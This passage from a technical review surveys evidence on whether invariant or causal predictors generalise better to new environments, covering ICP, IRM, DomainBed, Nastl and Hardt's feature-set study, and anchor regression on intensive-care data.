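The last two columns show that the choice of test can matter as much as the amount of data. Zhang and colleagues say their own tests found more causes than ICP in simulations partly because tests on residuals can miss changes in the coefficients. In their comment on the ICP paper, Wenliang Pan and Canhong Wen reported that ICP also found fewer of the true causes as the correlation between predictors rose.

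Flexible tests for nonlinear relations need still more data. Patel measures the distance between the conditional distributions in different environments. This method can recover the causes only if the error in estimating that distance is smaller than the distance for the non-invariant set of variables that comes closest to invariance. The error generally shrinks more slowly than $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the size of the *smallest* environment, so halving the error takes more than four times as many cases in that environment. Including one small hospital can therefore limit what a study of twenty large ones can establish.

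More environments can reveal more violations of invariance, but dividing a fixed number of cases among them leaves fewer in each. Wu and colleagues therefore recommend merging similar conditions when separate regressions would be too imprecise, as with the yeast deletion strains, which had only one sample each.

### When no set passes

Large samples create the opposite problem, because real relations are rarely exactly invariant. Suppose exposure and the noise in severity have variance 1 in each of ten towns, and the effect of exposure is 1 in nine of them and 1.1 in the tenth. With 100 patients per town, the discrepancy is about one standard error, and exposure usually passes. With 10,000 per town, it is more than nine standard errors, so exposure fails. If the other sets fail too, ICP returns nothing. Yet using the pooled coefficient of 1.01 in the tenth town would raise the prediction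 error there by less than 1%.

Hansen objected to this in 2016. One response is to use Peters and colleagues' rule, which accepts any set that is invariant across all but $V$ of the environments. With $V = 1$, exposure passes again in the ten towns. The rule takes more computation, since with ten environments and $V = 2$ there are 45 groups of eight to try for every set. It also has less power, because each set has several chances to pass. The rule does not help if the effect differs slightly in every town, because the test will then reject every group if the sample is large enough.

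A soft penalty avoids the yes-or-no decision. In Gu and colleagues' method, exposure would have a weight of 0.03 in the ten towns, because each town's best predictions from exposure vary by about 0.03 around the pooled predictions. In a regression on exposure alone, setting $\gamma$ to 3.5 would lower the coefficient from 1.01 to about 0.9 instead of removing exposure. The weight is in the units of the target, so a doctor could judge whether a variation of that size matters.

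Wu and colleagues instead rank the sets by degree of invariance. When no set is exactly invariant, the probabilities they assign concentrate on the set for which the pooled and separate regressions differ least. This seems to be what Hansen asked for, but the set that comes closest to invariance need not contain any causes.

In this example, two towns are identical except that the effect of exposure is 1 in the first and 1.1 in the second. All the noise variances are 1, including the laboratory's. The table gives the average loss in log-likelihood per patient from using one regression for both towns. This loss determines the ranking.

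| Predictors | Loss per patient | Error of pooled fit |
|---|---|---|
| reading alone | 0.0003 | 0.68 |
| none | 0.0006 | 2.11 |
| both | 0.0006 | 0.50 |
| exposure alone | 0.0012 | 1.00 |

The reading comes closest to invariance and exposure is furthest from it, because the change is in the target's own equation and the laboratory still measures severity the same way. With tens of thousands of patients and no prior preference among the sets, the method would select the reading alone, which is an effect of the disease. ICP would reject all four sets and name no cause. A forecaster who trusts the laboratory might be content with the reading, but someone looking for causes is better off with ICP's empty result.

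## Whether invariant models predict better in new environments

A model used only for forecasting need not be exactly invariant or causal, as long as it predicts well in a new environment, such as another hospital. Researchers test this by fitting models to data from some environments and measuring their errors in held-out ones. They call this task domain generalisation, and by 2020 they had published more than thirty methods for it.

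### DomainBed

Those methods were hard to compare because each team had used its own data sets, networks and tuning. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) therefore compared ERM and eight of the specialised methods under the same conditions. Both researchers had helped to write the IRM paper a year earlier.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's test suite, DomainBed, contains seven collections of images. One of them, PACS, has photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. A network is trained on three of the styles and tested on the fourth, with each style used in turn as the test. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 20 random settings for every method and test environment. They repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

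The table gives the percentage of test images that the networks classified correctly, first averaged over the seven collections and then for Colored MNIST alone. CORAL and MMD are methods that make the distribution of a network's features similar across environments.

| Data used to choose the settings | ERM | IRM | Best method | ERM, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
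| held-out cases from the training environments | 67.0 | 66.0 | 67.2 (CORAL) | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| one training environment at a time, left out | 63.8 | 62.9 | 64.7 (MMD) | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| the test environment | 68.9 | 69.2 | 69.4 (MMD) | 58.5 | 70.2 |

No method beat ERM by more than one point. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also compared their ERM with the best published results on four collections, and it did better on all four, by 1.2 points on PACS and 2.0 on Office-Home, a set of pictures of everyday objects. They attribute this to a larger network, random crops and colour changes during training, and careful tuning. They also say that some rival methods might outperform ERM with the same changes.

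The result is weaker evidence against invariance than it appears. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that in every collection except Colored MNIST, the environment changes the images but probably not the right label for a given image, so a sketch of a dog is still labeled "dog." This is close to pure covariate shift, under which an invariance criterion has nothing to remove. They also doubt that the collections are realistic, since anyone who wanted to classify cartoons would label a few cartoons.

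### Choosing settings without seeing the test environment

DomainBed's more lasting contribution was to expose a problem that earlier papers often did not address. The modeller has to choose each method's settings, such as the strength of its penalty, without any data from the new environment.

Held-out cases from the training environments are a good guide for choosing a model if the new environment resembles the old ones. Holding out whole environments makes sense if the old and new ones all come from one population. Using the test environment to choose a model is cheating, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz included it only to see what the methods could do with nearly ideal settings.

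For IRM on Colored MNIST, the choice of rule changes accuracy by 18 points. The rules that use only the training environments fail there because colour predicts the label better than shape does in both of them, and is misleading only in the test environment. Validating on held-out training cases or on a left-out training environment therefore favours a network that relies on colour. Leaving one out also means IRM trains on a single environment, with no second one for comparison. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) describes the same effect during training, where saved versions of a network with high validation accuracy often do badly in the test environment.

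With ideal settings, IRM's average is slightly higher than ERM's, but only because of Colored MNIST. On the other six datasets, IRM averages 69.0% and ERM 70.7%.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete. This demand is fair but hard for invariance methods to meet, because the penalties that do best in validation on the old environments tend to be zero.

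### The image benchmarks since 2020

IRM has not overtaken ERM since. In *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), IRM scores 81.1% on PACS, compared with 83.8% for ERM. Several newer methods beat ERM in the same comparison, including Fishr, which makes the variance of the training gradients similar across environments and scores 85.5%. GMoE has the best score, 87.3%, but it changes the network's architecture, so its lead is not evidence for any particular training objective.

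*Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) compared training objectives in isolation by freezing a pretrained network and training only the part added on top. ERM and IRM both scored 62.2% on PACS and differed by less than half a point on two other collections. The paper's own causal method scored about two to four points higher. *A Causal Inspired Early-Branching Structure for Domain Generalization* (2024) likewise found that most methods did about as well as ERM on WILDS, a benchmark of difficult real-world shifts. Its own method beat the previous leader on three of four data sets.

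These leads are real but small, and in both cases the inventors of the winning method ran the comparison. Given DomainBed's results, a two-point lead is weak evidence until someone else has tuned the competing methods.

*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) argues that invariance methods do well on data in which a simple misleading signal, such as colour, changes strongly between environments. The shifts in DomainBed are mostly subtle and involve many features at once. The amount of data also matters. On a version of Colored MNIST with 500 training images, accuracy in the new environment was 72% for IRM and 69% for ERM. With 2,000 images, it was 91% and 90%.

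### Causal features against all features

IRM might fail because of its penalty or its tuning, even if the argument for stable causes is right. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested that argument more directly. They used 16 prediction tasks with named variables, drawn from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, to check whether models restricted to causes of the target did better in new environments.

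They sorted the variables by consulting published research and, for two hospital tasks, a medical practitioner:

- *Causal* features almost certainly affect the target, and it is hard to argue that the target affects them.
- *Arguably causal* features include these and any others that plausibly affect the target, even if the target may also affect them.
- *Anticausal* features are almost certainly effects of the target and hardly could be causes.

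In the diabetes task, the environments are racial groups. Education, sex, marital status and former smoking count as causal. Obesity, diet and exercise are only arguably causal, because a diagnosis often changes how people live. High blood pressure and heart disease are anticausal.

For each set of features, Nastl and Hardt trained a range of standard models, including boosted trees and neural networks. In all 16 tasks, the models with every feature had the best accuracy in both old and new environments, up to the margin of error. Models with the arguably causal features came next, and those with the causal features came last. In seven tasks, the causal models also lost significantly more accuracy in the move to a new environment. They lost less in only one task, predicting deaths in hospital, because they made the same prediction for nearly everyone.

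The most surprising result is that adding the anticausal features to the causal ones improved accuracy in the new environments in all five tasks. On their own, the anticausal features were useless in the training environments, and in two of the tasks they did extremely badly in the new environments.

Nastl and Hardt also tested methods that look for invariance themselves. They ran IRM, risk extrapolation and three related methods on the eight tasks with enough training environments, and none improved on a standard model with the arguably causal features. But they chose settings by accuracy in the training environments, the same rule that had made IRM useless on Colored MNIST, so this test is less fair to invariance than their comparison of feature sets. They also applied ICP to six tasks, and it identified any causes in only one.

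Nastl and Hardt moved single features in and out of the sets and tried 500 random subsets per task, to guard against mistakes in their sorting. The only exceptions came from the task of predicting whether a student will answer a question correctly, where dropping the skill being tested, such as rounding, improved predictions in the new environment. The skill is one of the clearest causes in the study. Nastl and Hardt call the result an oddity, but it is a reminder that a cause's effect can change between environments.

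### Missing causes and mild shifts

The small size of the causal sets accounts for much of the result. In the hospital mortality task, Nastl and Hardt counted five of 7,491 features as causal, but more than five variables affect whether a patient dies in hospital. The theorem about causal coefficients requires all the direct causes, so it does not apply to a model with only five of them.

The arguably causal sets are a fairer test, and with them the gap nearly disappears. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, examined tabular data with the same classification of features. The table gives percentage accuracy in new environments, from the slides they presented in 2026. The Group DRO method gives extra weight to environments with large errors.

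| Method | Causal features | Arguably causal features | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| boosted trees | 69.9 | 76.7 | 77.0 |
| neural network | 69.7 | 73.8 | 73.3 |
| Group DRO | 69.6 | 73.5 | 72.3 |
| IRM | 61.2 | 63.0 | 64.9 |
| V-REx | 56.6 | 63.5 | 63.1 |

For boosted trees, adding the doubtful causes gains nearly seven points, and adding all the other variables gains another 0.3. For three of the other four methods, adding those other variables makes predictions slightly worse. The main lesson is that leaving out probable causes hurts prediction. The evidence that non-causes help is much weaker.

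IRM's weakness in this table is its low score in the old environments. With all features, it scores 14 points lower than boosted trees there, although its score drops less in the new environments, by 6.3 points compared with 8.2.

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, object that many of the supposed causes were not stable. They re-examine Nastl and Hardt's plots for the three tasks with the largest gaps. In the income task, Nastl and Hardt class place of birth and race as causal, but the relation of these features to income changes a great deal between environments, while that of many non-causal features barely changes. Either the features were misclassified or hidden confounders had disturbed the relations. In both cases, the model with all features had more stable information available.

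This objection defends the theory but makes it less useful. If researchers who have read the literature on a target can't identify its stable causes, an ordinary analyst won't either, and the methods that look for stability in the data did not find it here. Nastl and Hardt say that their results don't contradict the theory and only suggest that its assumptions rarely hold in such data. They add that this would not surprise social scientists, since smaller classes helped pupils much more in Tennessee than in California.

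Machlanski and colleagues also argue that the shifts were too mild. They simulate

$$y = ax + s\,b^\top r + \text{noise},$$

with $s = 1$ in training. A regression on $x$ and $r$ predicts better than one on $x$ alone if $s$ stays at 1, and worse if it changes to −1.

Suppose $r is a single variable, all the variances and both coefficients are 1, and $x$ and $r$ are independent. In the new environment, the full model then has error $1 + (1-s)^2$, and the model with $x$ alone has error $1 + s^2$. The full model is better as long as $s$ is above 1/2, so the relation has to lose more than half its strength before dropping $r$ improves prediction, even though the relation is not invariant. In their own simulations, Nastl and Hardt found that causal features predict better only after a strong shift.

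(Machlanski and colleagues call $r$ non-causal, but it appears in the equation for $y$. If that equation describes how $y$ comes about, $r$ is a cause whose effect has reversed, and the simulation shows the value of a stable predictor, whether or not it is a cause.)

Reddy and colleagues blame hidden confounders whose distribution differs between environments. A small example shows how these can favour the pooled fit. Let

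$$X \leftarrow U + N_X, \qquad Y \leftarrow X - 2U + N_Y,$$

where nobody observes $U$, which is constant within each environment but varies widely between them around an average of zero. Both noise terms have variance 1. Within any environment, $Y$ rises by 1 when $X$ rises by 1, which is also the causal effect. Across environments, a higher $U$ raises $X$ and lowers $Y$, so the pooled slope is close to −1.

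In a new environment with $U = 10$, the causal rule "predict $X$" has an error of 401. The pooled rule "predict $-X$" has the wrong sign but an error of only 5. The best rule subtracts twice the new environment's average $X$ from each $X$, which gives an error of 1. This rule needs a sample of predictors from the new environment but no outcomes. Reddy and colleagues ran a similar simulation in which IRM, V-REx and Group DRO all learned roughly the same misleading slope as ordinary regression. Adding summary statistics of $X$ in each environment to the regression corrected the slope, and adding a measured proxy for $U$ reduced the error further. They also prove that when a hidden confounder shifts in this way, good prediction requires relations specific to each environment.

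### Whether the benchmarks can show an advantage

On many benchmarks, models that are more accurate in the old environments are also more accurate in the new ones, and the relationship is close to linear. Researchers call this pattern "accuracy on the line". If it held everywhere, nobody would need an invariance criterion, because the best model for the old environments would also be the best for the new ones.

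Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that the line instead shows that a benchmark cannot test what it is supposed to test. Suppose a model that examines the lungs in an X-ray detects a collapsed lung correctly 80% of the time everywhere. Another model looks for the chest tube that doctors insert after the diagnosis, and is right 90% of the time in the hospital that supplied the data. If tubes are nearly as good a sign in the test hospital, say 85%, the tube model is more accurate in both hospitals and the line holds. But in a clinic where nobody has yet treated the patients, the tube model fails on the people who need a diagnosis. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a real case, a 2019 study of a medical data set in which a model had learned to rely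 on the tubes.

Salaudeen and colleagues consider a test valid only if relying on the misleading signal makes predictions worse in the test environment. An earlier workshop paper from the group, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, states the condition in terms of the signal's correlation with the target, which has to reverse or become much weaker relative to the noise. When the condition holds, the linear relation between models' accuracy in the training and test environments disappears. Salaudeen and colleagues checked data sets from DomainBed and WILDS and found that most still show this relation. They recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change some relations sharply, and warn against averaging results over data sets.

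They are right about what these benchmarks can show. ERM's success on PACS is little evidence of how it would do in a case like the chest tubes. But relying on the unstable signal fails, by definition, on any benchmark that meets their condition, so success there doesn't show how often such shifts happen. A hospital deciding between two models needs to know both how each copes with a bad shift and how likely one is. Nastl and Hardt put the burden of proof on the defenders of causal methods, who should produce real data sets where those methods succeed. They suggest two candidates, predicting deaths from pneumonia outside hospital and predicting deaths in hospital after a change of clinical information system.

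Some evidence suggests that harmful shifts are common and that averages conceal them. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) searched the test sets of widely used benchmarks for groups of cases on which models that were more accurate in the original environment were less accurate. It found such groups in every kind of benchmark examined, and some contained more than half of the test set. *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* (MIT EECS) reports that chest X-ray models that improved overall did worse on patients with an enlarged heart or with conditions of the lining of the lungs.

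A search of this kind will turn up some bad groups by chance, but chance is a poor explanation here because the cases within a group have something medically recognisable in common. However, the search used the test labels, and an analyst without them would not know which patients to worry about.

### Intensive care and gene deletions

The strongest favourable evidence on real data comes from Londschien and colleagues' study of nine intensive-care databases. Earlier studies of such data had found little benefit from specialised methods. Unstable relations are likely in intensive care because doctors give drugs that raise blood pressure to the sickest patients. The drugs' effect on blood pressure should be the same everywhere, but their association with death depends on how each hospital prescribes them.

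Six of the databases cover broadly similar patients. Londschien and colleagues trained models on five of these and tested them on the sixth, repeating this for each of the six. They then trained models on all six and tested them on three less typical databases: one from a Chinese children's hospital, one of patients with infections at a Chinese hospital, and one from a group of hospitals around Chicago. They used the database as the anchor and applied both linear anchor regression and a version built on boosted trees.

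Anchoring the boosted trees reduced the squared error in predicting creatinine, a marker of kidney function, a day ahead by around 1% for four of the databases and 3% for the children's hospital. Anchoring the linear model reduced the error by 1% to 3% for three databases. For predicting acute kidney injury, anchoring improved a measure of accuracy for rare events by around 4% at the children's hospital.

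These percentages sound trivial, so Londschien and colleagues restated them as the number of local patients a hospital would need to train an equally good model by itself. Anchoring roughly doubled that number for several databases. The gains were largest where the outside data were least useful to begin with, as the theory of anchor regression predicts.

The main weakness is again the choice of settings. The gains depend on a good value of $\gamma$, which the modeller has to find without the new hospital's outcomes. Leaving out one database at a time usually selected a $\gamma$ between 1 and 4, which was reasonable for the six similar databases but too small for the unusual ones, where anchoring could help most. Choosing for the worst case instead of the average doesn't work well either, because some hospitals' patients are simply harder to predict. In the linear models, the best $\gamma$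 also fell about tenfold whenever the ordinary penalty on the coefficients rose tenfold, so a $\gamma$ based only on the expected size of the shift may be far off.

Anchoring helped even when the anchors were diagnosis codes, which doctors assign at the end of a stay. The theory excludes such anchors because the patient's condition influences them.

Invariance should be even better suited to predicting the effect of deleting a gene, because a deletion intervenes on a predictor and usually leaves the target's own equation unchanged. The yeast experiments test this on deletions that were new to the method, and six of ICP's eight checkable predictions were right. But they measure whether a method finds pairs of genes where deleting one strongly affects the other. They don't show that an invariant regression predicts a gene's activity level more accurately than a pooled one.

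Both successes come from previously collected data. Londschien and colleagues did not study a model in use on a ward, where doctors might change their treatment in response to its warnings and so alter the relations the model depends on.

*Invariant Causal Set Covering Machines* (2023) tested another invariance method on data from Nastl and Hardt. As the models grew, the method generally kept selecting causal features, while an ordinary version of the same algorithm sometimes stopped finding more of them. But the training data included both the old and new environments, so the experiment tests whether invariance finds causes, not whether it improves prediction in an environment left out of training.

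### Larger and more varied training data

The alternative to an invariance criterion is to train on so much varied data that few environments are new. Results on PACS hint at how much the features matter. ERM scored 62.2% with frozen features in one study and 83.8% with a fully trained network in the other. The studies also differ in other ways, but this 22-point gap is much larger than the gap between ERM and IRM within either study, which was at most three points.

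Intensive care allows a closer comparison. Londschien and colleagues cite a large model that Burger and colleagues trained on similar data in 2025 without relying on invariance. At a hospital not included in its training data, the model did as well as one trained on several thousand local patients, which is about what the anchor models achieved. Quadrupling the outside data helped about as much as doubling the local data, but a hospital with few patients may still find it easier to get the outside data.

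The variety of training tasks seems to matter more than the amount of data. *Understanding the Surprising Generalization Properties of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) studied models that learn from many tables and then make predictions for a new one. Each training task uses one column as the target and some of the others as predictors, so a table with ten columns can supply about 5,000 tasks. With the amount of data held fixed, performance on new tables rose with the number of tasks. This gives some support to the view that training on many tasks can replace an explicit invariance criterion. However, a model of this type is normally given some labelled rows of the new table before it predicts the rest, which is closer to adaptation than to prediction in an environment without any outcomes.

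Variety in the training data does not remove the trade-off that invariance methods face. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned two models that answer questions about images, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5-VL, on pictures with misleading cues. As the share of such pictures in the fine-tuning data rose, both models got better at pictures with new kinds of misleading cue but worse at ordinary pictures, where the usual cues are helpful. Collecting the pictures also required someone to know which cues were misleading, which is the kind of knowledge that environment labels are supposed to supply.

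A high score from a very large model is also hard to interpret. If a network was trained on images from across the web, its training data probably included many cartoons, so its success on the cartoons in the PACS benchmark doesn't show how accurate it would be on images from a newly released scanner.

The table sets the main comparisons side by side.

| Study | What changes | Environments | Methods | Result in new environments |
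|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz | mostly the style or source of images | 3 to 6 per collection | ERM, IRM and seven others | no method more than one point above ERM |
| *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* | style of images (PACS) | 4 | ERM, IRM and newer methods | ERM 83.8%, IRM 81.1%, best 87.3% |
| *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* | style or source of images | 4 per collection | ERM, IRM and a new causal method, on frozen features | ERM and IRM level, new method about 2 to 4 points ahead |
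| Nastl and Hardt | population or place | old and new groups in each of 16 tasks | standard models with causal or all features | all features best in every task, up to the margin of error |
| Machlanski and colleagues | one relation reverses (simulated) | 1 for training, 2 for testing | regression on stable or all features | all features better without the reversal, stable feature better with it |
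| Londschien and colleagues | hospital, country and type of patient | 9 databases | anchor regression and anchored boosted trees | errors 1% to 3% lower in several databases at a good γ |
| Peters and colleagues | deletion of a gene | 2 | ICP and rival methods | 6 of 8 predictions correct, against 1 or 2 of 8 for rivals |
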